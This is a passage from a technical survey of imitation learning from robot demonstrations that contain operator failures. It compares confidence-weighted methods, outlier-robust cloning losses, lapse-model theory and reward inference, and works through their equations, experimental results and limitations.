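The policy now has to match the weighted demonstrations, so it no longer gains from reproducing every failure at its recorded frequency.

### IC-GAIL: match the whole mixture

Any error in 2IWIL's predicted scores carries over into the imitation stage. The second algorithm, IC-GAIL, avoids predicting scores. It leaves the demonstrations as they are and adds bad steps to the policy's side of the comparison:

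p′(x) = α p_policy(x) + (1 − α) p_bad(x)

Because p and p′ contain the same bad steps in the same proportion, they are equal only if p_policy equals p_good. There is no separate sample of bad steps, but weighting the scored steps by 1 − r provides a substitute. The objective is

E_demo[log(1 − D(x))] + α E_policy[log D(x)] + E_scored[(1 − r(x)) log D(x)]

In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy, updates the discriminator to increase this objective, and then improves the policy by reinforcement learning with −log D(x) as the reward.

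If α is small, the policy's own steps hardly affect the discriminator and learning is slow. Wu and colleagues therefore raise α to 0.7 whenever it is lower, and rescale the bad steps to make up the remaining 0.3. This biases the result. If the true α is one third, a policy that matched the altered mixture perfectly would take only 48% of its steps from good behaviour. Wu and colleagues got better experimental results than this calculation suggests, and do not explain why.

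### Results and the effect of noisy scores

Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on five tasks in which simulated robots learn to run, hop or swim. One third of the demonstration steps came from a fully trained policy and the rest from two partly trained versions of it. The researchers gave confidence scores to 20% of the steps.

Both algorithms did much better than unweighted adversarial imitation. IC-GAIL came close to the fully trained policy on four of the five tasks. 2IWIL learned faster, which matters when practice on a robot is expensive, but IC-GAIL generally ended with the better policy. Training on only the scored steps, with weights, was not enough. This baseline reached about 0.2 on the walking task and at least 0.4 on the others, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the fully trained one. Adding more unscored steps improved both algorithms.

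Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the scores on one task, a four-legged "ant", and both algorithms proved fairly robust. This is probably because the scores enter both losses linearly, so errors that average zero largely cancel over many steps. Human scoring errors may not average zero. For example, annotators who can't see a loose grip on the video will overrate every loose grip.

The scores in these experiments came from a classifier trained on the demonstration data, not from people. The bad data came from policies that moved poorly and included no human slips or dropped objects. The results therefore support the algorithms under favourable conditions but provide little evidence about human failures.

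Annotators may also use the scale differently. Suppose a second annotator ranks the actions in the first example the same way, but scores the right ones 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.4. The failed share is then 22% instead of 10%.

### CAIL: learning the scores from a few rankings

Rankings avoid the problem of scale, because an annotator only has to say which of two trajectories is better. In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) use a small number of ranked trajectories to learn a score βᵢ for every step. Their method, CAIL, has two losses. The inner loss is an ordinary imitation loss with each step weighted by its score, and the outer loss measures how well the result agrees with the rankings.

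The inner loss comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of generative adversarial imitation whose discriminator contains a reward function. The outer loss adds up that reward over each ranked trajectory and applies a penalty when a worse trajectory receives a higher total than a better one. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Make a trial update of the model's parameters using the current scores: θ′ = θ − μ ∇L_in(θ, β), where μ is the learning rate.
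2. Change the scores in the direction that lowers the outer loss at θ′.
3. Discard the trial update and make a real one from θ using the new scores.

If the inner loss is a weighted sum of step losses ℓᵢ, the chain rule gives the effect of each score on the outer loss:

∂L_out / ∂βᵢ = −μ ∇L_out(θ′)ᵀ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

A step's score therefore rises when learning from that step would also improve the agreement with the rankings. Lee and colleagues' filter compares gradients in much the same way, but uses trusted demonstrations and computes its scores only once. Zhang and colleagues prove that CAIL's outer loss never increases from one round to the next if the inner and outer gradients point in sufficiently similar directions. This result does not guarantee good scores if the rankings cover too few kinds of failure.

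The experiments used 200 trajectories per task, with 10 of them ranked. Two tasks were standard simulations. In the others, a simulated and a real robot arm had to carry a bottle around an obstacle to a platform. The table gives the average return, or total reward, where higher is better:

| Method | Reaching | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −62.9 | −34.3 |
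| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −120.6 | −52.4 |
| AIRL, no weights | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237.0 | −597.8 |
| Oracle | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35.4 | −31.1 |

On the real arm, CAIL succeeded in all 100 trials, while unweighted AIRL succeeded in 33%. CAIL's advantage over 2IWIL is less certain. It was not statistically significant on the ant task or the simulated arm, and 2IWIL used evenly spaced scores that Zhang and colleagues derived from the rankings and acknowledge were probably inaccurate.

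CAIL needed very few rankings on the reaching task, where its return was −8.0 with two ranked trajectories and −7.8 with all 200. It also did better than the other methods on the ant task after Zhang and colleagues removed all the optimal demonstrations, so it does not depend on having them.

The robot demonstrations included collisions and missed targets, but Zhang and colleagues constructed them by hand to imitate operators of different skill. They leave learning from sets with more failures to future work. CAIL also must interact with the environment during training, and each run on the real arm took about 39 hours.

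### Transferring scores from another robot

Sometimes a similar task already has scores. Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, train a score predictor on a source robot, which may be a simulation, and adapt it to a target robot with no scores. The two robots can have different joints and sensors, so the same numbers may mean different things. The method works as follows:

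1. Train an encoder that turns the source robot's steps into a shared representation, and a decoder that predicts scores from it.
2. Keep both fixed and train a second encoder for the target robot, until a discriminator can no longer tell the two robots' encoded steps apart.
3. Apply the original decoder to the target robot's encoded steps to obtain their scores.
4. Use those scores as weights in adversarial imitation.

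The second stage compares short sequences as well as single steps, because similar steps can occur at different points in a task. For example, placing the bottom of a burger bun resembles placing the top, but only the bottom comes before the filling. Another discriminator compares the sequences of predicted scores.

Cao and colleagues transferred scores from a simulated arm with seven joints to one with five, which had to reach the centre of a plate:

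| Failures in the set | Success, no weights | Transferred scores | True scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of time | 42.8% | 92.8% | 100.0% |
| Collisions, alongside some imprecise successes | 21.2% | 52.4% | 59.6% |

The transferred scores closed 87% of the gap between using no weights and using true scores in the first set, and 81% in the second. Success remained low in the second set even with true scores, so something other than the scores was limiting the policy. The states in that set also omitted the position of the arm's tip, which made the two robots harder to align.

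These are failures in the ordinary sense, though they come from simulated robots rather than human accidents. The method's main limitation is that each action on one robot must have a counterpart on the other. A different mix of good and bad data can also distort the match, because the method tries to make the distributions of scores alike. When Cao and colleagues changed the mix in the source data, the return on an ant task fell from 1,525 to 1,346, a fairly modest loss.

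### Treating the demonstrations as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from examples of one known class and an unlabelled mixed set. The known class could be trusted demonstrations. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) instead uses the policy's own attempts as the known class, so its method, UID, needs no trusted demonstrations, scores or rankings.

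UID assumes that a share κ of the demonstrations resembles what the policy currently does. It subtracts that share from the demonstrations when training the discriminator, which maximises

min{0, E_demo[log(1 − D(x))] − κ E_policy[log(1 − D(x))]} + κ E_policy[log D(x)]

An untrained policy performs badly, so the demonstrations that resemble its behavior should mostly be bad. Subtracting them leaves the better demonstrations as the target. The subtracted share changes as the policy improves.

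Wang and colleagues added UID to two adversarial imitation methods and tested each on simulated movement tasks with faulty data, which came either from partly trained policies or from a good policy with noise added to its actions. The average return rose in all 12 comparisons, by 8% to 52%. They also tested UID on 10 recordings of people using a robot to fit a nut over a peg, only three of which they classed as good based on total reward. UID did better than the four methods they compared it with, but 10 recordings are too few to establish how it handles human errors in general.

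Wang and colleagues prove that the objective reaches its optimum when the policy matches the entire demonstration set, including the failures. They describe this as learning from good examples first and from the others later. This is a weakness for someone who wants to avoid the failures altogether, because the benefit may depend on stopping training before the policy learns to imitate them.

### Comparing trajectories with a clean reference set

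A set of verified demonstrations makes it possible to estimate the weight directly. By the earlier derivation, r(x)/α equals p_good(x)/p(x), the density ratio between clean and recorded data. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, estimate this ratio for whole trajectories. They train a classifier d(τ) to tell clean reference trajectories from the contaminated set, showing it equal numbers of each. The weight is

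w(τ) = d(τ) / [1 − d(τ)], limited to the range from 0.001 to 2

A trajectory that the classifier rates as equally likely to come from either set has d = 0.5 and a weight of 1. One to which it assigns a 10% probability of being a reference trajectory has a weight of 0.11.

The upper limit, C, matters because the true ratio can be as high as 1/(1 − ε), so a limit of 2 is enough for contamination of up to 50% of trajectories. Pandian and Baheri prove an error bound that does not contain ε, as long as C is at least 1/(1 − ε). However, the guarantee still weakens as contamination rises, because the bound multiplies the classifier's error by (1 + C)². This factor is 9 at 50% contamination, with C at 2, and 121 at 90%, where C has to be 10.

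The tests used four simulated movement tasks and corrupted 20% to 100% of the trajectories, for example by adding noise to the actions or shuffling the recorded next states. Weighted cloning kept over 80% of its performance on clean data with up to 60% of trajectories corrupted. Plain cloning lost about 0.8 percentage points of performance for each additional percentage point of corrupted trajectories.

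The results with noise in every trajectory's actions are hard to explain. Weighted cloning scored above 10,000 on one task, compared with about 2,500 for plain cloning. Yet the set had no clean trajectories left to give more weight to, and Pandian and Baheri state that they did not train the policy on the reference set. Cloning the reference set alone would be an obvious alternative for anyone with that much verified data (20% of the expert trajectories), but they did not compare their method with it.

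Here, as in Lee and colleagues' filter, good steps score poorly if they resemble nothing in the reference set. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) instead proposes weighting actions by their advantage, which is how much better they are than what the current policy would do. An action's weight is zero if its score is one half or less, and equals its score otherwise.

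### Weights in large robot policies

Earlier advantage-based methods usually needed complete state information and a well-trained estimate of action-values, both of which are hard to obtain for a robot that works from camera images. *SARM* (2025) instead uses a pretrained visual model to estimate how much progress the robot makes over the next few steps, and weights the cloning loss by that estimate.

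*Grana* (2026) uses a simpler scheme, giving each action a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0 based on how much the estimated progress changes between adjacent frames of 30-frame-per-second video. For human actions in a task with nine stages, an action receives full weight if it advances the task by more than about 1.2% per second, a pace that would finish the whole task in 86 seconds. It receives no weight if the task moves backwards by more than about 0.4% per second. Pauses and slow repositioning of the gripper therefore keep half weight, whereas a strict progress filter might remove them.

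Progress estimates can miss small mistakes because many of the models that produce them are trained to predict steady progress throughout a demonstration. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using retries as evidence of mistakes. An annotator marks only the moment when the operator starts to correct a mistake. The model, ReTVL, then learns that the state's value should fall shortly before that moment and rise after it. Elsewhere in successful demonstrations, it learns from the fraction of time elapsed.

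To weight a short chunk of actions, Qin and colleagues compute the change in value over the chunk, Δ, and compare it with the mean m and standard deviation s for the whole dataset:

w = (Δ − m + 2s) / 4s, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A chunk with average progress gets a weight of 0.5, one that is one standard deviation below average gets 0.25, and one that is two or more standard deviations below gets 0. When an operator misses a grasp and tries again, the miss should get a low weight and the correction a high one.

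Qin and colleagues trained the value model on 30 annotated trajectories per task and used it to weight up to 200 others. They tested the resulting policies on a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task:

| Task | No weights | Progress-based weights | ReTVL weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
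| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

The middle column uses the same weighting formula with a model that learned only how long the robot still needed to succeed. ReTVL correctly assigned a higher value to the state before a mistake than to the state at the retry in 74% of comparisons, while the progress-based model did so in 30%. With 20 trials, a 15-point difference on one task is only three successes, but the improvement appeared on all four tasks. Of the weighting studies discussed here, this one provides the best evidence that weights can help when operators correct their own mistakes. It does not show how well weights work when the operator never recovers.

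### When the scores are confidently wrong

Weighting reduces contamination only if failed steps receive lower weights on average than good ones. If the four wrong actions in the first example scored 0.95 and the eight right ones 0.9, the wrong actions' share of the total weight would rise from 33% to 35%. Systematic operator errors are the most likely to receive such high scores because they are smooth and consistent.

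This can be checked by hand-labelling a sample of steps, grouping them by score, and counting the good ones in each group. Of 50 steps scored near 0.9, about 45 should be good. If only 30 are, the scores are too high and the r(x)/α formula will not recover the good distribution, although the ranking may still be useful for a filter. The sample should include the phases where failures begin, because a score can be accurate on average but wrong around the grasp.

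Scores that a model learns from the same contaminated data can also become unreliable when good demonstrations are scarce. Wang and colleagues tested two such methods on the ant task with different shares of good demonstrations. One takes its weights from the discriminator in adversarial imitation, and the other from the cloned policy's own likelihood. Both worked well when half the data was good. When less than a quarter was good, the discriminator method did no better than unweighted adversarial imitation, and the likelihood method did worse than plain cloning. A model trained mostly on failures can treat them as normal and give them high weights, which reinforces the error. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tries to avoid this by starting from a small amount of supervision and refining its scores while the policy practises.

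### One score for a whole trajectory

A single weight for a trajectory affects its good and bad steps equally. If a demonstration has 111 good steps and 5 bad ones, a weight of 0.2 removes most of the good steps' influence, while a weight of 0.9 keeps nearly all of the bad steps' influence.

*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) compares weighting whole trajectories with weighting the subtasks within them. An earlier method, BED, learns a weight close to 0 or 1 for each trajectory, penalising those whose actions, path or final state disagree with the majority. GiB then divides the trajectories into subtasks, such as picking up a mug and closing a drawer. It measures how far each subtask lies from the typical pattern in the trajectories that BED accepted, and gives the most unusual subtasks a weight of 0. Both methods assume that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones.

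The simulation data combined an expert's demonstrations with those of five people without technical backgrounds, who made errors naturally. The average success rate over four tasks was 65% without weights, 71% with BED and 73% with GiB. On a real arm, where the researchers staged the errors, full-task success was 15%, 45% and 70%, in the same order. The real-arm result needs caution because training on only the good demonstrations also gave 15%, and BED, which aims to select those same demonstrations, should not have done so much better. Dividing trajectories into subtasks probably helps, but the simulation suggests a smaller benefit than the real-arm figures do.

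Fixed subtasks also cause problems when an operator retries a step, because the retry shifts the subtask boundaries. Sojib and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters for data with many corrected mistakes.

### Too few effective demonstrations

Uneven weights can leave the policy with much less data than the size of the set suggests. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is

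n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If all weights are equal, n_eff equals the number of demonstrations. In the first example, it is 9.6 out of 12. If 20 of 200 demonstrations have a weight of 1 and the other 180 have a weight of 0.01, n_eff is only about 24. The training data may then cover too few starting positions and grasps, as with the smallest budgets in Lee and colleagues' banana experiment. Capping the largest weights raises n_eff but gives the failed data more influence.

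Very small weights may also fail to keep the network from learning faulty steps. If each recorded state occurs only once and the network is large enough to fit every action, the loss for a faulty step is lowest at the recorded action whether its weight is 1 or 0.01. The small weight slows learning, but the network can still learn the mistake with enough training. Setting the lowest weights to exactly zero avoids this, and stopping training early helps to some extent.

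## Imitation losses that resist outliers without labels

Confidence scores require a source such as annotators, rankings or a verified reference set, but outlier-robust losses do not. These losses favour the behaviour most common in the data, on the assumption that it is the intended one, so they depend on most steps being good.

### Limiting the influence of one odd step

With a squared-error loss, a recorded action pulls on the policy in proportion to its distance from the policy's prediction, so outliers pull hardest. The Huber loss caps this pull because it is squared up to a threshold and linear beyond it. Suppose that in one state, nine recorded actions keep the arm still and a tenth, a slip, moves it 10 cm. A policy trained with squared error moves the arm 1 cm, while one trained with a Huber loss with a threshold of 1 cm moves it 0.11 cm.

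*ACE-Ego-0* (2026), a robot model trained partly on first-person video of people, uses a Huber loss for the human actions because software estimates them from the images and its tracking sometimes fails. Training also gives less weight to implausible jumps, and keeps the ordinary loss for the more accurate robot recordings.

Trimming ignores the highest-loss samples altogether. The developers in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, fine-tuned a policy on human interventions and found that about 5% to 10% of the samples had unusually high losses. They dropped every sample in a batch whose loss exceeded

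ℓ_cut = max(chosen quantile of the batch's losses, ℓ_min)

The fixed minimum, ℓ_min, stops the filter from discarding samples when all the losses in a batch are low. According to the study, a high loss is not in itself evidence of a wrong action. A correct recovery can have a high loss because the policy has seen few like it.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) instead uses a loss that includes actions near the recorded one as well as the recorded action itself. This suits small errors such as a shaky hand or an overshoot. It should help less when the person opens the gripper by accident, because holding the can is not close to releasing it.

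### Training on the median batch

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced robust behaviour cloning (RBC), which builds on an older statistical tool called median-of-means. Median-of-means estimates an average by splitting the numbers into random groups, averaging each group and taking the median of those averages. A few extreme values can distort the averages of a few groups, but they barely move the median.

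RBC does the same with the cloning loss. For a batch Bⱼ of b recorded steps, the loss is

ℓⱼ(π) = −(1/b) Σ log π(a | s)

and the objective is

min over π, max over π′ of medianⱼ [ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)]

The second policy, π′, serves as a rival. Some batches have a high loss only because their actions are hard to predict, and subtracting the rival's loss on the same batch removes much of that difference. The rival improves by predicting typical batches better than π does, so π has to predict them well too. Training repeats the following steps:

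1. Shuffle all the recorded steps and split them into batches of size b.
2. Compute the loss difference between the two policies on each batch.
3. Find the batch with the median difference.
4. Use that batch to update π so that the difference falls, and π′ so that it rises.

Batches must be small enough that most are clean. Liu and colleagues require a batch size b ≤ 1/(3ε), where ε is the fraction of steps that are faulty. Of N steps, εN are faulty, and each can spoil only one batch. The limit guarantees at least 3εN batches, so at most a third contain a fault. At ε = 0.1, the largest permitted batch has 3 steps, and a random batch of 3 is clean with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A batch of 10 would be clean with probability 0.35, so the median batch would probably contain a fault.

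This limit allows only single-step batches when ε is above one sixth, and no batches when ε is above one third. Liu and colleagues define the problem for any ε below one half, so their guarantee covers only part of that range.

Liu and colleagues tested RBC on four simulated control tasks in which robots learn to hop, walk or run. The demonstrations were 60,000 steps from a well-trained policy. They replaced the actions in up to 20% of the steps, chosen at random, with extreme or random values. RBC earned nearly as much reward as the oracle-clean baseline, while plain cloning failed. At 15% corruption, plain cloning still fell short of the expert even with 80,000 steps. RBC took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as the oracle to reach 95% of the expert's reward, which is a practical slowdown.

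However, Liu and colleagues changed the recorded actions but not the states that followed, so their corruption resembles a recording fault more than a real failure such as a crash. The next state still shows the result of the original, correct action. When an operator really opens the gripper, the can falls, and the rest of the recording shows the consequences. Liu and colleagues also chose the steps to corrupt at random, which spreads the faults evenly, so good actions outnumber bad ones in nearly every part of the task.

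### What the guarantee says about return

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least about 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected return J satisfies

J(expert) − J(learned) ≤ C / (1 − γ)² × √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ)

Here C is an unspecified constant, γ is the discount factor and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The first term under the root shrinks as the number of steps N grows. The second, τ, is the final value of the training objective. It includes any error left by imperfect optimisation and a part proportional to ε, which more data does not reduce.

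We can test the bound by keeping only the part that depends on ε and ignoring constants. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is

√0.01 / (1 − 0.99)² = 0.1 / 0.0001 = 1,000

If each reward is between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Even a policy that earned nothing would satisfy the bound, so the bound is uninformative here. In general, it becomes informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)², again ignoring constants. Here that threshold is one faulty step in 10,000, or about one faulty step in every 86 demonstrations of the can task.

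RBC did well at contamination rates thousands of times higher, so the bound is very pessimistic for the tasks Liu and colleagues tried. The experiments are therefore a better guide for practitioners than the theorem, but they cover only scattered faults.

### Reweighting by the policy's own likelihood

A cloned policy gives common actions a higher probability than rare ones. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, use that probability as a weight for the next round of cloning. Each round maximises

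Σᵢ π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ) log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where π_old is the policy from the previous round. The first round gives every step a weight of 1, so it is plain cloning.

If the policy can set its probabilities freely in each state, the new probability of an action is proportional to its count times its old probability:

π_new(a | s) ∝ n(s, a) π_old(a | s)

After t rounds, the odds between two actions are therefore the original odds raised to the power t. The table shows the probability of the right action in two states. In the first, 60% of the recorded actions are right. The second is the earlier example near the bin's edge, where operators dropped the can on 10 of 12 visits.

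| Round | 60% right in the data | 2 of 12 right in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain cloning) | 60% | 17% |
| 2 | 69% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 84% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.03% |

With more rounds, the probability of the right action in the first state approaches 1, and so does the probability of dropping the can in the second. Plain cloning would still have carried the can to the bin on one in six visits to the second state.

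With more than two actions, the right one only needs to be the most common. If 40% of the actions are right and two different mistakes make up 30% each, the right action reaches 68% after five rounds. If the other 60% are all the same mistake, the right action falls to 12%. Scattered mistakes are therefore much less dangerous than a systematic operator error.

For continuous actions, how tightly the actions cluster matters as well as their share of the data. Suppose 70% of movements are correct with a spread of 2 cm, while 30% repeat one error with a spread of 0.5 cm. If both groups follow a bell curve, the error's peak is 1.7 times as high, and the policy may learn the error although most of the data is good. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge this limit. Consistent with it, their method did worse when every faulty action was exactly zero than when the faulty actions varied.

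They tested the method on simulated movement tasks, replacing a trained policy's actions at random steps. Their full method trains five policies on separate parts of the data and averages them, for five rounds. In one comparison on four tasks, the average scores were as follows, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One cloned policy | 0.20 |
| One policy, reweighted | 0.37 |
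| Five cloned policies, averaged | 0.44 |
| Five policies, averaged and reweighted | 0.75 |

Averaging produces much of the gain, and reweighting adds to it. Sasaki and Yamashina estimate that the method takes 25 times as much computation as plain behavioral cloning.

In another test, the share of random actions ranged from 5% to 100% across demonstrations and averaged 52.5%. Good steps were thus slightly in the minority, but the bad ones were too scattered to form a peak of their own. The method matched the expert on all three tasks. 2IWIL did too, but it also needed confidence labels and practice in the environment.

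In all these experiments, the error rate did not depend on the state. Sasaki and Yamashina leave state-dependent errors, which they note are more common in the real world, to future work. Liu and colleagues, whose RBC did better in a direct comparison, add that reweighting reduces the influence of informative steps that are hard to predict.

### Keeping the demonstrations that agree

The same idea can apply to whole demonstrations. Hussein, Crowe and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, give each demonstration d a weight w_d between 0 and 1 and solve

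min over w, max over π of H_w(π), subject to Σ w_d = M

Here H_w is the policy's entropy, or randomness, averaged over the states in the weighted demonstrations, and M is the number of demonstrations the practitioner trusts. The inner step finds the most random policy that matches the weighted demonstrations on a set of features, such as whether the cup already contains water. The outer step chooses the weights that make this policy as predictable as possible. Demonstrations that contradict the rest make the policy spread probability across different actions, so the outer step tends to lower their weights.

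Suppose six demonstrations pass through one state, where four correctly turn left and two turn right. If all six count equally, the policy has an entropy of 0.64. With M = 4, keeping only the four left turns reduces the entropy to zero. With M = 2, keeping either two left turns or the two right turns gives zero entropy, so the objective does not distinguish the failures from the good demonstrations. With M = 5, at least one failure must be kept. The method therefore needs a reasonably accurate M, which Hussein and colleagues assume is known. M can be estimated from a hand-labelled sample, but the method then requires some labels.

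*Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, by Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the method and includes a test with people. Three participants recorded 36 correct demonstrations of making tea, and the researchers added faulty ones that left out an ingredient. Plain cloning became less accurate as the number of faulty demonstrations grew, while the robust version held steady until they outnumbered the correct ones. In both simulated control tasks, where the faulty demonstrations took the opposite action to the expert's, performance also collapsed once most demonstrations were faulty.

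Random demonstrations were easier to exclude, even when they outnumbered the correct ones, because random actions raise the entropy by themselves. As with likelihood weighting, the failed demonstrations hardest to exclude are those that are consistent with one another. The method also handles only discrete actions.

### When a slip changes what happens next

Newer theory deals with lapses that affect the rest of the trajectory. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that at each step a person follows the intended policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from some noise distribution. This extends the lapse model to a more general kind of lapse. The person actually carries out each lapse, which determines the next state, so later steps may show situations that a flawless demonstrator would never meet.

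They prove that learning the intended policy from recordings alone can require a number of demonstrations that grows in proportion to

(1 − η)^−(H+2)

where H is the number of steps in the task. For the 116-step can task, this factor is about 3 when η is 1%, 430 when it is 5% and 250,000 when it is 10%. The underlying difficulty is that long stretches without a lapse become rare: at a 10% lapse rate, only about one 116-step demonstration in 200,000 contains none.

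This worst-case result holds even if the learner knows the lapse rate and the noise distribution. Many real tasks are easier because an operator who slips can often recover. Liu and colleagues' bound has no such exponential factor, but it assumes that corruption leaves the rest of the demonstration intact, and it allows an error that never shrinks to zero.

Asking the demonstrator for further help avoids the exponential growth. If the policy attempts the task and the demonstrator then gives an action for each state the policy reached, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with H. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on language models that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7. The teacher had a 20% chance of making its first error at each token (a short piece of text) and produced random tokens after that. Their interactive method reached perfect accuracy, while plain cloning learned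 nothing useful. The method can't be used with recordings alone, and a person may find it hard to judge actions in states they did not steer the robot into.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) identify another weakness of the usual cloning loss in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. When no candidate policy fits the data exactly, minimising this loss can produce an arbitrarily bad policy even though a good candidate exists. One reason is that a single recorded action can dominate the total loss if the good candidate gives it almost no probability. Contamination creates this mismatch, since a recorded drop has almost no probability under a policy that never drops the can.

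Robust estimators can avoid the problem in principle. The ρ-estimator, for example, keeps the error within a constant factor of the best candidate's, regardless of task length, but it requires a min-max optimisation that Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical. They also prove that any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses can, in the worst case, multiply the mismatch by a factor proportional to the length of the task. This result still applies when a Huber loss replaces squared error.

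### A majority in every state

The need for a majority is easiest to see in a classifier. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, show that a symmetric loss can make imitation robust. For a classifier's output m, such a loss satisfies ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = c, where c is a constant. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the expected loss is

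(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εc

If the label error rate ε is below one half, wrong labels shrink the loss and add a constant, which leaves the best classifier unchanged. Above one half, the sign of the loss flips, so the best classifier becomes the opposite of the correct one. If the error rate varies between states, the same calculation applies to each state separately.

A global majority of good data does not ensure a majority in each state. At the bin's edge in the can example, local contamination was 83% although only 10% of the trajectories failed. Robust losses can make matters worse in such a state:

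- Huber loss: in the earlier steering example, squared error gave a movement of 4 cm to the left, whereas a Huber loss with a 1 cm threshold gives 5.8 cm, almost the full 6 cm of the failures.
- Trimming: after plain cloning, a drop has a loss of 0.18 and a correct action has a loss of 1.79, so a filter would discard the correct actions first.
- RBC: the 12 visits to the edge are a tiny part of about 11,600 steps, so the median batch seldom contains one. The guarantee averages errors over the states the expert visits, which allows a large error in a rare state.

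Sriraman and colleagues express the requirement as a condition for learning when the noise is unknown. They assume that the intended policy always takes the same action in a given state. Let α be an upper limit on the lapse rate, and let ρ be the largest share of lapses that can go to any one action. The condition is

α(1 + ρ) < 1

The right action then appears with probability at least 1 − α, and any particular wrong action with probability at most αρ. The condition requires 1 − α to be larger than αρ, so the right action is the most common one in every state. If all lapses could go to the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and the lapse rate has to stay below 50%. If no wrong action can account for more than a tenth of lapses, the lapse rate can be as high as 90%.

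Some such assumption is unavoidable. If operators turned left on 60% of visits and right on 40%, the recordings alone cannot show which turn they intended. *Imitating the Imperfect* resolves the ambiguity by also using the identity of each demonstrator and an expert's verdicts on a few steps. Its method, LEOS-IL, learns to predict which demonstrator produced each step. Because demonstrators differ in how often they act well, this helps to separate the steps into two groups, and the expert's verdicts show which group is good. The main experiments used five verdicts, but one worked about as well.

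The tests used six simulated demonstrators, each of whom mixed the same good and bad policies in different proportions. The returns on the four-legged ant task were:

| Method | 50% of steps good | 10% of steps good |
|---|---|---|
| LEOS-IL | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| Adversarial imitation, good steps only | 5,660 | 5,542 |
| Adversarial imitation, all steps | 1,387 | 1,440 |
| Tangkaratt and colleagues | 102 | 2 |

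Tangkaratt and colleagues' method needs most of the data to be good. When that wasn't the case, it did far worse here than adversarial imitation with no protection against outliers, so a robust loss can hurt performance when the contamination rate is unknown.

LEOS-IL needs to interact with the environment and to know who gave each demonstration. It also assumes that all demonstrators share the same good and bad behaviour, whereas real operators have their own bad habits. If a badly placed camera causes all of them to make mistakes equally often, their identities will not help separate good steps from bad ones.

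## Inferring rewards while discounting outliers

Robust cloning losses fail in states where the wrong action is the most common one. IRL may avoid this, because a single reward function has to explain the choices in every state. Near the bin's edge, operators dropped the can on 10 of 12 visits, but in thousands of other steps they carried it towards the bin. A reward that explains those steps also assigns a low value to dropping the can at the edge. This works only if the algorithm can treat the ten drops as mistakes, and the Boltzmann model makes that difficult.

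### Five crashes in a hundred choices

Suppose an operator faces the same choice 100 times, carries on safely 95 times and crashes the arm 5 times. Let Δ be the value gap, meaning the value of carrying on minus the value of crashing. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model puts the odds of carrying on at exp(Δ), so the best-fitting gap is

Δ = ln(95/5) = 2.94

The answer doesn't depend on how bad a crash really is. All five crashes might be thumb slips by an operator who strongly wants to avoid crashing.

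A gap's size matters only relative to other gaps. Suppose the same operator prefers a fast path to a slow one in 73% of choices, which gives a gap of 1.0. The inferred reward then makes a crash about three times as bad as taking the slow path, and a planner using this reward would accept a crash risk of up to 34% to avoid the slow path. If a crash is really 50 times as bad, the limit should be 2%. Changing β does not help because it rescales both gaps equally.

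Now add a lapse rate of 10%, with lapses falling evenly on the two actions:

P(crash) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(Δ)) + 0.05

Lapses alone would now produce, on average, five crashes in 100 choices, so the crashes are no longer evidence that the operator has only a weak aversion to crashing. But the data also no longer set an upper limit on the gap Δ, because the fit keeps improving as Δ grows. The improvement gets smaller and smaller, and the likelihood of the data at Δ = 5 is already within 4% of its value at an infinite gap. The data still set a lower limit of about 2.7. The same lapse rate barely changes the estimate of the everyday preference for the fast path, which rises from 1.0 to 1.1.

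An unlimited crash penalty is also a problem, because a planner might then keep the arm still. A practitioner can cap the penalty or put a prior on it, but its size then comes from the practitioner rather than the demonstrations.

### Separating lapses from preferences

The practitioner rarely knows the lapse rate, and the crash frequency in one state is a single number that cannot determine both the lapse rate and the gap. Every row of this table fits the 100 choices equally well:

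| Lapse rate | Best-fitting gap | Crashes per 1,000 choices if the gap doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.94 | 3 |
| 5% | 3.61 | 26 |
| 8% | 4.51 | 40 |
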